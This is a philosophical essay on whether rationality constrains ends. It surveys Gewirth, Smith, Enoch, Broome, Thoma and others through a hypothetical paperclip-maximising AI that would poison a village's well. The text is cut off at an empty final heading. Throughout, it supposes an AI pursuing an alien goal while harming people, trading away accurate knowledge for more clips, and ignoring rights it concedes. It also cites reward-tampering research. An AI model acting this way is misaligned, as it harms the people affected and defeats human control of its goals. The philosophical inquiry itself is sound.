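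Many people reject moral commands because they find it mysterious that anything could have authority over us regardless of our desires. Hampton argued that this objection, if it succeeds, applies equally to the instrumental norm. An instrumentalist who says that the builder *ought* to build the factory, and not merely that it wants to, relies on the same kind of authority.

This parity argument removes one objection to moral requirements, but it does not establish any of them. Even if we convince an instrumentalist that reason can require something of an agent regardless of the agent's desires, we would still need to show that reason requires the builder to spare the well.

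Finlay agrees that either both kinds of norm exist or neither does, but concludes that neither does. He thinks that people must be able to break a genuine norm of reason, and that it must be reasonable to expect them to follow it. He then tries to state the instrumental norm so that it meets both conditions.

If the norm of instrumental reason told us to take the means to everything we desire, it would be easy to break, but it would demand too much. A man may want to give his wife a sapphire ring and discover that he can get one only by stealing it. Surely reason doesn't require him to steal it. The norm would still demand too much if it required him either to take the means or to stop wanting the end. Someone may value world peace and believe that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population, but reason doesn't require her either to do that or to stop valuing peace.

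We might therefore follow Kant and apply the norm only to ends that a person *wills*. If willing an end just means actually trying to bring it about, it is reasonable to expect people to take the means to the ends they will. But a person who never tries to bring about an end doesn't will it, so she has not broken the norm. Finlay examines several versions of this idea, including those of Sidgwick, Hampton and Korsgaard, and concludes that none meets both conditions.

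Finlay proposes that each desire for an end gives rise to its own requirements, without any general norm. The builder ought to build the factory given her desire for clips, while the woman with the same beliefs ought to build the workshop given her concern for the villagers. Korsgaard's argument then does not apply, because Finlay denies that there is a command of reason for norms about ends to support. But an instrumentalist who accepts this view can no longer claim that reason favours the builder's choice, only the undisputed point that the factory serves what she wants.

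### Values in place of ends

Other philosophers reject instrumental rationality for nearly the opposite reason. They think the value of what we do matters more than instrumentalists suppose, and that merely having an end matters less.

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that people cannot create reasons for themselves just by adopting ends. A would-be murderer doesn't acquire a reason to poison his victim by making it his goal to kill him. Raz holds a "facilitative principle", on which whenever something is worth doing and nothing defeats the reason to do it, we have a reason to take steps that would make it possible, even if it is not among our ends. His example is Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about her two-year-old child. She has a reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to deny that she also has a reason to buy food.

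If this is right, the builder's interest in paperclips gives it no reason to build the factory, and the villagers' need for water may give it a reason to protect the well. Raz assumes that value gives everyone reasons and doesn't try to prove it to someone who doubts it. Williams would reject the assumption. But Raz does account for part of instrumentalism's appeal, which is that a murderer who forgets the poison fails in a way unrelated to the wickedness of his plan. Raz agrees that our ends affect what it is rational for us to do, but he denies that they are reasons.

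Sylvan's rejection in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* is more thorough. Sylvan thinks that much of what philosophers call means-end reasoning isn't about means. Suppose I intend to respect your privacy and so decide to knock before I enter your room. Knocking is what respecting your privacy consists in at that moment, not a means of bringing about more respect for privacy. Sylvan argues that an intention like this, when rational, is rational because it expresses something the person values, and that we can explain apparently instrumental cases in the same way.

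The paperclip maximiser is a hard case for this account. It treats clips only as something to produce in the greatest possible number, and if Yudkowsky has described it correctly, it doesn't value them. Sylvan's account would then not explain why its intention to build the factory is rational. An instrumentalist may take this as a reason to reject the account, since the factory is clearly the better way to make clips. Sylvan could reply that this shows only that the factory would be effective, not that the intention to build it is rational.

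### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

Korsgaard argues from a norm about means, while other philosophers try to derive moral requirements directly from what it is to be an agent. Their approach is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms or goals bind every agent because being an agent involves them. Similarly, anyone who plays chess must move the bishop diagonally, because that is part of playing chess.

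Alan Gewirth gave one of the most detailed arguments of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He sets out what an agent must accept from its own point of view, on pain of contradicting itself:

1. I am doing something voluntarily, for a purpose.
2. So I regard my purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I could not act for any purpose at all without some freedom and well-being. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
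4. So I must hold that other agents ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being, which is to claim a right to them.
5. I claim this right because I am an agent with purposes, and not because of anything special about me.
6. So I must accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth uses "well-being" to mean the conditions an agent needs to act successfully, beginning with life and physical health. If the argument works, the builder contradicts itself when it poisons the well. It acts for a purpose, so it must claim rights for itself, and it must then grant the same rights to the villagers, who also have purposes and need water to pursue them.

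Step 5 stops the builder from claiming a special right as the world's best maker of paperclips. Gewirth argues that if the builder based its right on that talent, it would have to admit that it would have no right without the talent. But without the talent it would still have purposes and still need freedom and well-being to pursue them.

The maximiser could reject step 2. Yudkowsky's machine never judges that clips are good, even in the weak sense that Gewirth intends. But defenders of Gewirth could reply that regarding a purpose as good requires only being moved to pursue it. If so, step 2 applies to the maximiser, but the rest of the argument cannot rely on a stronger sense of "good".

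Step 3 doesn't fit the maximiser perfectly either. The maximiser needs working parts to make clips, but it would give them up for a higher total of clips. Gewirth could accept this, because a human may also give up her life for a cause. As long as the maximiser has anything left to do, it needs the ability to do it.

Step 4 is the easiest to refuse. Suppose a second machine, which wants only staples, is trying to steal the builder's wire. The builder has good reason to lock the wire away, and may threaten the other machine or offer it a deal. But it needn't think that the staple machine *ought* not to steal the wire. Bernard Williams made a similar objection to Gewirth in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), arguing that an agent can want others not to interfere with it, and act to stop them, without believing that they have any reason to leave it alone.

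Gewirth replies that an agent who denies step 4 has to accept that others may take away its freedom, while also holding that it must have its freedom. These claims contradict each other only if "may" and "must" are used in the same sense. The builder must have wire to make clips just as a fire must have oxygen to burn, and this need implies nothing about what the staple machine ought to do.

In *Bounding the Impact of AGI* (2014), the computational linguist András Kornai applies Gewirth's argument to machines that act for purposes and reason about the consequences at least as well as humans do. He argues that it would lead such machines to behave morally, provided that someone can show formally that it is conclusive. Even a conclusive proof might not be enough. A paperclip maximiser could follow every line of the proof, agree that poisoning a village well would involve it in a contradiction,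 and poison the well anyway, because it chooses actions by how many paperclips they would produce, not by whether they are consistent with the rights of other agents. Gewirth's supporters could then call it irrational, but we could not count on the proof to protect the villagers.

### Smith's ideal agent

Humeans often rely on Michael Smith's contrast between beliefs and desires, but Smith has more recently argued that every agent is required to have certain final desires. His argument uses only beliefs, desires and the capacities that go with them, all of which Humeans accept. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis 2016) sets out Smith's argument.

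Smith notes that some concepts include a standard for judging the things they apply to. Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what makes one toaster better than another, and the same is true of burglars and tennis players. He thinks "agent" is also such a concept. An agent acts on beliefs and desires, so a good agent has, and exercises to a high degree, the capacities to know the world and to realise its final desires in it. An ideal agent would exercise both capacities fully and in a wide range of circumstances.

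An agent's ability to get what it wants can conflict with its ability to know the world. Suppose an agent has a final desire to believe a certain claim, whatever the evidence. If it were ideally good at getting what it wanted, it would believe the claim even when the evidence was against it, and would then be worse at knowing the world. Smith thinks an ideal agent's mind would not be divided in this way if adding something could make it more coherent. A sufficiently strong desire not to interfere with its own ability to form beliefs would make it more coherent, so he concludes that an ideal agent would have that desire.

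Smith then extends this desire to the agent's future capacities and to the capacities of other agents. An agent that wants to believe the claim next year will face the same conflict then, so an ideal agent would also want to make sure that it keeps its capacities and to leave them alone in the future. An agent also can't reliably exercise its capacities unless other agents leave it alone. Smith argues that it would be arbitrary for an agent to care about the capacities of its future self but not those of the other agents it relies on, since they all have the same interest in being left alone. An ideal agent would therefore want to help all agents to have rational capacities, and not to interfere when they exercise them. Since Smith holds that an agent's reasons depend on what its ideal counterpart would want, he concludes that every agent has a reason to help and not to interfere.

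Davis points out that these requirements concern rational capacities and not happiness. Smith's argument gives the builder a reason to spare the well if the poison kills the villagers or damages their minds, but it may not if the poison only makes them miserable and leaves them able to think and act as well as before. Davis also asks what an agent should do when helping and not interfering conflict. He argues for at least a presumption in favour of not interfering, and defends the stronger view that not interfering is always required, while helping is required only sometimes. On the stronger view, the builder could not justify poisoning the villagers by using its profits to educate a larger number of people elsewhere.

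On this view, ideal agents can have a wide variety of final desires, so one of them might want paperclips and go on making them. But it would also care about the rational capacities of others, so its utility function would no longer be alien to human values.

We can construct Smith's conflict even for an actual paperclip maximiser, which has no desire to believe anything for its own sake. Suppose a collector offers it 1,000 clips to alter its memory so that it believes the village never existed. It works out that this false belief will lead to planning errors that lose it 50 clips, so it accepts, and ends up with 950 more clips and less knowledge of the world. Smith's ideal agent would refuse, because it would care more about its own capacity for knowledge than about 950 clips.

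The maximiser has no internal conflict when it accepts the offer, because it treats knowledge as a means to paperclips and gives it up when it expects to get more paperclips by doing so. Smith considers an agent that puts getting what it wants first, and finds that option unappealing because he thinks that knowing the world is part of being a good agent, whatever the agent wants. A maximiser has no concern of its own that would lead it to agree with him.

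The step from oneself to others is also doubtful. Smith says that it would be arbitrary to protect one's own capacities and not those of other agents. But the maximiser will use its own future capacities to make paperclips and the villagers will not, a difference that matters a great deal to its goal. We can call this difference arbitrary only if we assume that something other than paperclips matters. Chappell's complaint that the Tuesday man failed to treat like cases alike had the same problem. And a maximiser powerful enough to defend itself might not need to rely on the villagers at all.

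### Agents and shmagents

Suppose a constitutivist argument shows that any agent, simply by being an agent, is subject to a norm that protects the villagers. The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should care. He imagines a "shmagent", a being that lacks whatever is essential to agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. When constitutivists tell it that it doesn't count as an agent unless it accepts their norm, it replies that it is happy to be a shmagent. The rules of chess give someone a reason to move a bishop diagonally only if she has a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks we would likewise need a reason to be agents before the rules of agency could give us reasons, and constitutivists cannot get that reason from the rules themselves.

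Some constitutivists answer that agency, unlike a game of chess, is inescapable, because we cannot stop being agents and still decide what to do. Anyone who asks whether she has a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, as agents do. Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game does not give us a reason to care about its rules. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess every day may still have no reason to play well.

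However, constitutivists need not rely on inescapability. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have greatly overestimated the shmagency objection because they have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* replies that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems possible, since a man who had no reason to become a parent may still have a reason to feed his child. Enoch's demand for a prior reason to be an agent may therefore be too strong, though constitutivists must still explain how the nature of agency gives anyone a reason.

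The paperclip maximiser may be a fairly realistic example of a shmagent, depending on what counts as an agent, though most of this debate treats the shmagent as a device for testing a theory. For Smith, an agent needs only beliefs and desires that combine to produce its behaviour. The maximiser has these, or something close enough, so Smith's conclusion should apply to it if his argument is sound. Gewirth also requires an agent to regard its purposes as worth pursuing.

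In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) requires still more of a rational agent, which must employ rational principles and not merely conform to them. A pocket calculator conforms to the rules of arithmetic, while a pupil who checks her answer because she knows she may have forgotten to carry a digit employs them. The maximiser Yudkowsky describes seems more like the calculator, because it takes the best means to its end without ever thinking that it ought to.

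An engineer could narrow the gap by building a maximiser that reviews its own plans. It might discover that it chose the workshop because of the fault in its planner, recognise this as a failure to take the best means to its end, and correct it. It would then be using the norm of taking the means, not just conforming to it, even if it had never asked whether paperclips are worth making. According to Korsgaard, such a machine could not regard the norm as binding, because nothing would give its end authority. But it does everything the clever man does when he corrects a flaw in his plan for revenge, and we readily said that the norm applied to him.

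The inescapability reply also works less well against the maximiser than against a human sceptic. A person who asks why she should be an agent has to treat some answers as better than others, and a constitutivist can try to show her what that commits her to. The maximiser doesn't ask why it should be an agent. If it sends the villagers a letter claiming a right to build its factory, it seems to have accepted step 4 of Gewirth's argument, and they can reply that they have the same right to their well. But it will have written the letter because it expected that to lead to more paperclips, and it could do so without believing that anyone, itself included, has rights.

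## Whether expected utility theory can stay silent about ends

Kantians claim that anyone who accepts a norm about means is also committed to a norm about ends. Decision theory looks like a counterexample. Its axioms rule out certain combinations of preferences as irrational but seem to place no limit on what an agent may want. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, describe this as the usual interpretation of the theory.

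John Broome argues that expected utility theory cannot be neutral about ends. If he is right, anyone who calls a set of preferences incoherent must also accept that rationality limits what an agent may care about.

### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between gambles. A gamble gives each of several outcomes with a known probability, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. Theorists now usually state their assumptions as four axioms:

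- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability at which it is indifferent between having B for certain and a gamble that gives A with that probability and C otherwise.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when we mix both with the same third option. For example, it would rather have a coin toss between A and C than a coin toss between B and C.

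The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, some utility function represents them, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

We can find the agent's utilities by asking it about gambles. Since the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, let 1,000 paperclips have a utility of 1 and no paperclips a utility of 0. The utility of 700 clips is then the chance of winning at which the agent is indifferent between 700 clips for certain and a gamble that yields either 1,000 clips or none. For the paperclip maximiser this probability is 0.7, so it would stop preferring the factory if the chance of success fell below 70%. For the agent whose utility is the square root of the number of clips, it is about 0.84, so that agent would choose 700 clips for certain over a factory with an 80% chance of success.

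The axioms do not specify what the outcomes are. A, B and C could be heaps of paperclips, recovered patients or poisoned wells. The theorem gives each coherent agent a utility function, but it provides no way to rank one agent's function above another's.

### How the paperclip maximiser scores

The paperclip maximiser compares gambles by their expected number of clips. Its preferences are complete, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. They are also transitive, because if one number is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, then the first is larger than the third.

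To check independence, suppose the maximiser's project goes ahead only if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the maximiser gets 300 clips from a warehouse instead. Choosing the factory then gives 0.5 × 800 + 0.5 × 300 = 550 expected clips, and choosing the workshop gives 0.5 × 700 + 0.5 × 300 = 500. The coin halves the factory's advantage but cannot reverse it, so the maximiser still prefers the factory.

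Wedgwood makes the same point about money. If "preferring" A to B just meant expecting more money from A, anyone with coherent probabilities would automatically have coherent preferences. He calls this a silly interpretation of preference, partly because rational people buy insurance that costs more than its expected payout. But this kind of interpretation accurately describes an agent that chooses by the expected amount of one thing. The maximiser's coherence is therefore no evidence that it has thought carefully about its goal, since an agent that maximised the expected number of staples or blades of grass would be coherent in the same way.

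Continuity causes some trouble if there is no limit to the number of clips. In a version of the St Petersburg paradox, which Wedgwood discusses in terms of money, a machine tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It makes 2 clips if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected number of clips is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 4+\tfrac{1}{8}\times 8+\dots = 1+1+1+\dots$$

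which is infinite. The maximiser would give up any finite number of clips for one use of this machine. Even a tiny chance of using it would also have an infinite expected value, so no probability would make the maximiser indifferent between that chance and 700 clips for certain.

A limit on the number of clips solves this problem. If the machine can never make more than $2^{100}$ clips, about a million trillion trillion, one use produces only 101 clips on average. A paperclip maximiser in a finite world can therefore satisfy all four axioms.

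### A money pump

The theorem establishes what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, but not that an agent ought to satisfy them or that violating them will do it any harm. Those claims need other arguments. The best known is the money pump, which shows how an agent with cyclic preferences can pay for a series of trades and end up with what it started with.

Imagine a traveller who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. He would pay £10 to act on any of these preferences. He has a ticket for a mountaineering trip, and he pays a travel agent £10 to exchange it for a ticket to Rome. He then pays £10 to cancel Rome and stay at home, and another £10 to go mountaineering instead. He now has his original ticket back but is £30 poorer, and the agent can offer him the same trades again.

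A traveller who saw this coming might refuse the first exchange. But a different series of offers catches him even if he knows about all of them in advance:

- On Monday, he can book Rome for a fee of £10.
- If he doesn't, on Tuesday he can book mountaineering with no fee.
- If he turns that down too, on Wednesday he can choose between Rome with no fee and staying at home.

He works backwards from Wednesday, when he would stay at home because he prefers that to Rome. On Tuesday, then, he would in effect be choosing between mountaineering and home, and would book mountaineering. So on Monday he is choosing between Rome with a £10 fee and mountaineering, and he pays the fee. He could have gone to Rome without the fee by waiting until Wednesday and choosing it then.

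Instrumentalists find the argument attractive because it assumes only that the traveller would rather keep his £10, not that he ought to visit Rome or ought to stay at home. His mistake, according to the argument, is losing money and getting nothing for it. The argument needs a travel agent willing to make the right offers, so it shows that the traveller is vulnerable to a loss, not that he will suffer one.

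Nobody can exploit the paperclip maximiser like this. If it has permission to build the workshop, it will give up to 100 clips to exchange this for permission to build the factory. It would demand at least 100 clips to change back. It accepts only exchanges that don't lower its expected number of clips, so a round trip can't lower that number either.

### Maurice's holidays

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses "Humean" for anyone who believes that no preference can be irrational. An extreme Humean believes only this. A moderate Humean adds that some *combinations* of preferences are irrational, even though no single preference is. She can criticise someone whose preferences are not transitive, or someone who prefers to do action B despite preferring the result of action A and having no intrinsic preference between the two actions. Instrumentalists who call the traveller irrational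 but find no fault with the paperclip maximiser are usually moderate Humeans.

Broome's example is Maurice, who has the same preferences as the traveller but can explain them. He enjoys looking cultured when he chooses Rome over mountaineering. If he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, he would look like a coward, but nobody will think him a coward for staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. He therefore says that he is choosing between four outcomes, not three. From best to worst, they are:

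1. staying at home when he could have gone to Rome;
2. Rome;
3. mountaineering;
4. staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

If we give these outcomes utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, Maurice's choices maximise utility and the cycle disappears.

Some redescriptions like this are clearly right. Amartya Sen gives the example of a guest who takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. Her choices seem to form a cycle until we notice that taking the big apple and leaving her host the small one is rude.

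But we can do the same for anyone, including the traveller who offers no explanation. Three holidays make three pairs, and if we describe each holiday by the one he must turn down to take it, we get six outcomes, such as "Rome instead of mountaineering" and "Rome instead of home". Each belongs to only one pair. Transitivity constrains a person's choices only when the same outcome appears in two preferences, as B does when he prefers A to B and B to C. So no set of choices between two holidays at a time could violate it.

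A Humean might answer that transitivity still applies to Maurice's full ranking. He prefers staying at home after turning down Rome to going to Rome, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering, so he must prefer the first outcome to mountaineering. But he can never act on this last preference. If mountaineering is available and he stays at home, he has turned down mountaineering, which is a different outcome. Broome therefore argues that if any redescription is acceptable, rationality places no limits on practical preferences, the ones that a person might have to act on, and the moderate Humean's position on them is the same as the extreme Humean's.

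Broome suggests two ways to avoid this. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let Maurice distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes, but require him to be indifferent between them unless they differ in such a way. Either way, we have to decide whether it is rational to care about looking like a coward. If it isn't, Maurice must rank both ways of staying at home equally, and his preferences are cyclic after all.

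No Humean can accept either proposal. If reason requires someone to be indifferent between two outcomes, then a preference between them is irrational, whatever else the person wants. Broome concludes that a Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

### Replies to Broome

Dreier, who defended the means/ends rule, thinks Broome's solution restricts people's preferences too much. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home *because* of how the two options are related. Maurice's preferences would be irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care about that relation, but they need not be irrational if he does care. To find out, we can ask him to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home when staying at home means turning down only Rome. If he would prefer to stay at home in that case, he does see it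 as different from staying at home when that means turning down mountaineering. This test uses another of Maurice's own preferences, so the Humean doesn't have to decide whether looking like a coward matters.

Dreier's question won't work for everyone with the same cycle of preferences. Suppose a woman likes skiing more than staying at home, and Rome more than skiing, but feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. We have no reason to expect her to give Maurice's answer, because her explanation involves two versions of Rome, not two versions of home. We could instead ask whether she would rather go skiing than have the kind of trip to Rome that makes her homesick. It seems fair to ask about the difference she offers as an explanation, though asking about every version of every option would be tedious, and few people have thought about such choices.

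If the traveller sincerely says that he cares which holiday he turned down, he isn't irrational by Dreier's test, even if he gives no further reason. The Humean can accept this result, because a man who really wants Rome-instead-of-mountaineering got what he wanted for his £10. Waiting until Wednesday could have given him only Rome-instead-of-home. A traveller who doesn't care about this difference still violates transitivity, so the requirement isn't empty.

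Other defenders of moderate Humeanism reply that Broome expects decision theory to answer a question that must be settled before the theory is applied. Savage said that a description of a decision should leave out nothing relevant, which they take to mean that it should already include everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim that both of his descriptions do this. If he cares only about the three destinations, his preferences are irrational. If he also cares whether he looks like a coward, he needs four outcomes, and his preferences are transitive. Decision theory assesses his preferences under whichever description he gives, and neither permits nor forbids changing that description.

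Whether preferences count as inconsistent depends on how we describe the outcomes. In an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the choice is between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 do, most people choose the gamble. The two pairs of programmes have the same results, so these preferences look inconsistent. But they are inconsistent only if we assume that people care about who lives and who dies, and not about whether the description mentions saving or dying.

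This reply concedes part of Broome's argument, because a charge of incoherence always depends on a judgement about which outcomes are the same. We also still need another theory of when a description is right, and Broome could raise his question about that theory too. A Humean would naturally answer that a description is right if it includes what the agent cares about, whether or not those things are worth caring about.

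Whether the Humean can give this answer depends on what she thinks preferences are. Wedgwood contrasts a formalist view, on which a utility function only redescribes how an agent ranks its options, with a realist view, on which the strength of a preference is a psychological fact. If the Humean treats preferences as only a summary of choices, Broome's argument works against her, because Maurice's choices fit his explanation perfectly and she can't say that it is false.

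She has another problem. Wedgwood points out that the theorem's proof only works if the same outcome can appear in many different gambles. "Staying at home when Rome was the only alternative" can't be a prize in a lottery whose other prize is mountaineering. If she describes every outcome by the choice it belongs to, she avoids the cycle but can no longer use the theorem to give Maurice a utility function.

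The Humean can do better if she thinks that caring about something is a real state of mind. Maurice may then be lying about cowardice, or may have invented the explanation after someone pointed out the cycle. If so, his preferences would be incoherent even though an observer couldn't prove it from his choices of holiday. She can remain moderate as long as she accepts that coherence depends on what people care about, which their choices may not reveal.

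### Whether Broome's argument applies to paperclips

Even if Broome were right about every Humean, his argument would not show that the desire for paperclips is irrational. Maurice has to defend his preferences because they seem to form a cycle, but the maximiser's don't. We also don't have to forbid an interest in paperclips to give transitivity some content. If we describe outcomes by the number of clips, transitivity already rules out cyclic preferences among them.

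If Broome's argument succeeds, it shows that there must be at least some differences between outcomes that it is irrational to care about. A very modest rule might be enough to deal with the traveller, such as a rule that it is irrational to care which holiday one turned down unless this affects something else, like one's reputation. Parfit would want a rule against caring whether pain falls on a Tuesday, but neither rule excludes the goal of making paperclips.

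The conclusion does rule out one defence of the maximiser, that its preference for 1,000 clips over 700 must be acceptable because no preference is irrational on its own. A critic who thinks that paperclips are in no respect worth wanting could then argue that a rational agent should be indifferent to the number of clips. But that premise about paperclips would come from an argument like Anscombe's or Parfit's, not from the example of Maurice's holidays.

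The villagers gain even less from Broome's proposals. The maximiser is indifferent between 700 clips with a clean well and 700 clips with a poisoned one, and most people would object to this indifference more than to its pursuit of clips. The proposals restrict the preferences an agent may have, but do not require it to have any. They might let us count a clean well and a poisoned well as different outcomes, because it would be rational to prefer the clean one, but it doesn't follow that an agent without this preference is irrational.

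### Whether reason requires an agent to maximise

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma argues that an agent can choose good means to its ends without maximising expected utility. One of her examples is the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes them all equally. He can give up 40 cookies for a coin toss that wins him either 100 or nothing. The toss has an expected value of 50 cookies, but Thoma thinks he could rationally accept or refuse it, because it isn't clear which choice better serves a desire for cookies. She thinks giving up 99 cookies for the same toss would usually be irrational.

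Given its utility function, the paperclip maximiser should build the factory, but a desire for as many clips as possible doesn't by itself determine how much risk an agent should take. An agent that wanted only clips and preferred the workshop's guaranteed 700 would not obviously be serving its goal badly.

Expected utility theory can accommodate some caution, as it does for the agent whose utility is the square root of the number of clips. Other kinds of caution don't fit any utility function. In an example by the economist Allais, someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the agent chooses first between lotteries A and B, and then between C and D:

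| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose B over A, because B guarantees them a million dollars. They also choose C over D, because C gives a much bigger prize for a slightly smaller chance of winning. If $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ are the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the preference for B over A requires

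$$0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0$$

and the preference for C over D requires

$$0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1.$$

No utilities can satisfy both. These preferences violate what Thoma calls separability, which is closely related to the independence axiom. Lotteries A and B give the same prize as each other for tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. If we ignore those tickets, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. On a separable view, the prize for those tickets should make no difference to either choice.

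We could redescribe the outcomes here, as Maurice did with his holidays. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million might be a more painful outcome than winning nothing in the other lottery. That may be true of many people, but Thoma points out that we can also imagine an agent who cares only about money and still has these preferences. A machine that wanted only paperclips could have the same preferences if the prizes were paperclips.

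To show that such an agent is irrational, defenders of expected utility theory use an argument similar to the money pump. Thoma's Frieda has Allais's preferences and faces the choice between C and D in two stages. If one of tickets 1 to 89 comes up, she gets nothing. Otherwise, she can take $1 million for certain or a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. She would then take the certain million, which amounts to choosing D. But beforehand she prefers C, and she knows she would later take the million, so she pays a small fee, say $100, to commit to the gamble in advance. Whatever ticket comes up, she ends up $100 poorer than if she had kept her money and taken the gamble when the time came.

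Thoma thinks our verdict on Frieda depends on which of her attitudes we treat as her ends. Suppose we include her attitudes to gambles themselves, so that she values certainty for its own sake. She then gets what she most wants at each stage, and we can't say she has chosen bad means. But allowing this means losing even the most modest rules about risk. An agent with a strong enough desire for certainty could choose a guaranteed 600 clips over a gamble that would give either 700 or 800, even though the gamble produces more clips whatever happens.

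Suppose instead that Frieda cares only about how much money she ends up with and uses gambles only as a means to it. Paying the fee is then a clear mistake. But she can avoid it without changing her preferences, by keeping her $100, waiting, and taking the gamble even though by then she would prefer the certain million. Since gambles are only means for her, nothing requires her to act on that later preference if either choice is a sensible way of pursuing money. Thoma concludes that neither way of understanding Frieda's ends gives us a reason to require separable preferences.

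Teddy Seidenfeld objects that this course of action isn't really open to Frieda, because she knows she will take the million. Thoma replies that it is closed to her only because she insists on following whatever preference she has at the time, and that we have no reason to call this insistence rational if only outcomes matter. Her reply seems right about what rationality requires, but someone who couldn't keep to the plan might still have good reason to pay the $100.

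Completeness is open to doubt as well. Wedgwood argues that the theorem needs an agent with preferences over infinitely many gambles, and that rationality can't require human beings to have that many. Some goods also seem impossible to compare precisely. A person may have no preference between a career in the army and one in the church, and still have none if the army salary rises by $500. She isn't indifferent between the careers, because then the extra $500 would make her prefer the army.

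An alien agent's preferences could have gaps like this too. Imagine one that wants both clips and staples but has no rate of exchange between them. It has 701 clips and, seeing no reason not to, exchanges them for 500 staples. It then exchanges the staples for 700 clips in the same way, and ends up with one clip fewer than it started with. The agent can avoid this kind of money pump by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It will then keep the staples when someone offers it 700 clips, although it still has no preference between the two.

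The rule has the slightly odd consequence that another agent with the same desires and the same 500 staples could accept the 700 clips if it had never had 701. But the rule prevents the loss, and it is hard to see why it would be irrational for an agent to take its past choices into account. The threat of exploitation therefore doesn't show that every rational agent must have complete preferences.

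Wedgwood describes how decision theorists can represent an agent with gaps in its preferences by using a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent may choose an option if at least one function in the set ranks it highest. An ordinary maximiser is then a special case, in which the agent's preferences are so definite that only one function fits them.

So a rational agent that wants only paperclips need not be a maximiser. This may reassure the villagers when the factory is risky, because a cautious agent might build the workshop instead, but it won't help them if the factory is certain to produce 1,000 clips. Thoma thinks an agent whose ends concern only outcomes should still choose an option that turns out better whatever happens, and the factory is that option for an agent that wants only clips.

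## Whether an alien goal can be told apart from a mistake

We could judge the factory-builder because we stipulated that it wants only paperclips. The villagers don't know what it wants. They just see it building a factory that will poison their well. It may want paperclips, in which case an instrumentalist will call its choice rational, or it may want to help them and be making a terrible mistake. To decide which, they have to work out its goal from what it does and how it is made.

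### A utility function for any behaviour

The villagers might look for a utility function that the machine's behaviour maximises. Unfortunately, there always is one. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows how to construct it. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ something the agent might do next. Then define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would in fact do } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

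The agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it does and would score less by doing anything else, so it maximises this function over any fixed number of steps.

Suppose a machine with the beliefs in our table builds the workshop and loses 100 expected clips. If its utility function assigns 1 to building the workshop and 0 to building the factory, it has made no mistake. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, and we could write a similar function for a flood. So it is no praise to say that a machine maximises something, because that is true of everything.

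The axioms of expected utility theory don't rule this out. Most of them concern gambles, and Shah points out that when the outcome of each action is certain, they require little more than transitive preferences. We can satisfy that requirement by ranking the history the agent produced above all others. This is the same trick as describing Maurice's holidays so finely that his choices no longer form a cycle.

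Limiting the form of the utility function gives the claim some content. If utility must depend only on the number of clips, and more clips must be better, then an agent that takes 600 clips when it could have had 1,000 for certain is not maximising utility. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which programmers train a machine with numerical rewards. Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which is one that depends only on the machine's present situation and what it does there, not on how it got there. One such task is to alternate between turning left and right at a crossroads where both roads lead back to the same spot. If one turn earns more than the other, always taking that turn is better than alternating, and if they earn the same, alternating is no better than always turning left.

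A reward that depends on the whole history can avoid this problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one that rewards a diamond-gathering machine only if it takes one step up, one step right and then stops. It adds that such a reward would be of little practical use, because programming the steps directly would be easier. As an explanation, Shah's function has the same defect. We can write it down only once we know everything the agent would do, so it can't help us predict anything.

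We still need a reason to choose one limit over another. If the villagers assume that the machine's utility depends only on clips, they have assumed the answer to their question.

### Charity in interpretation

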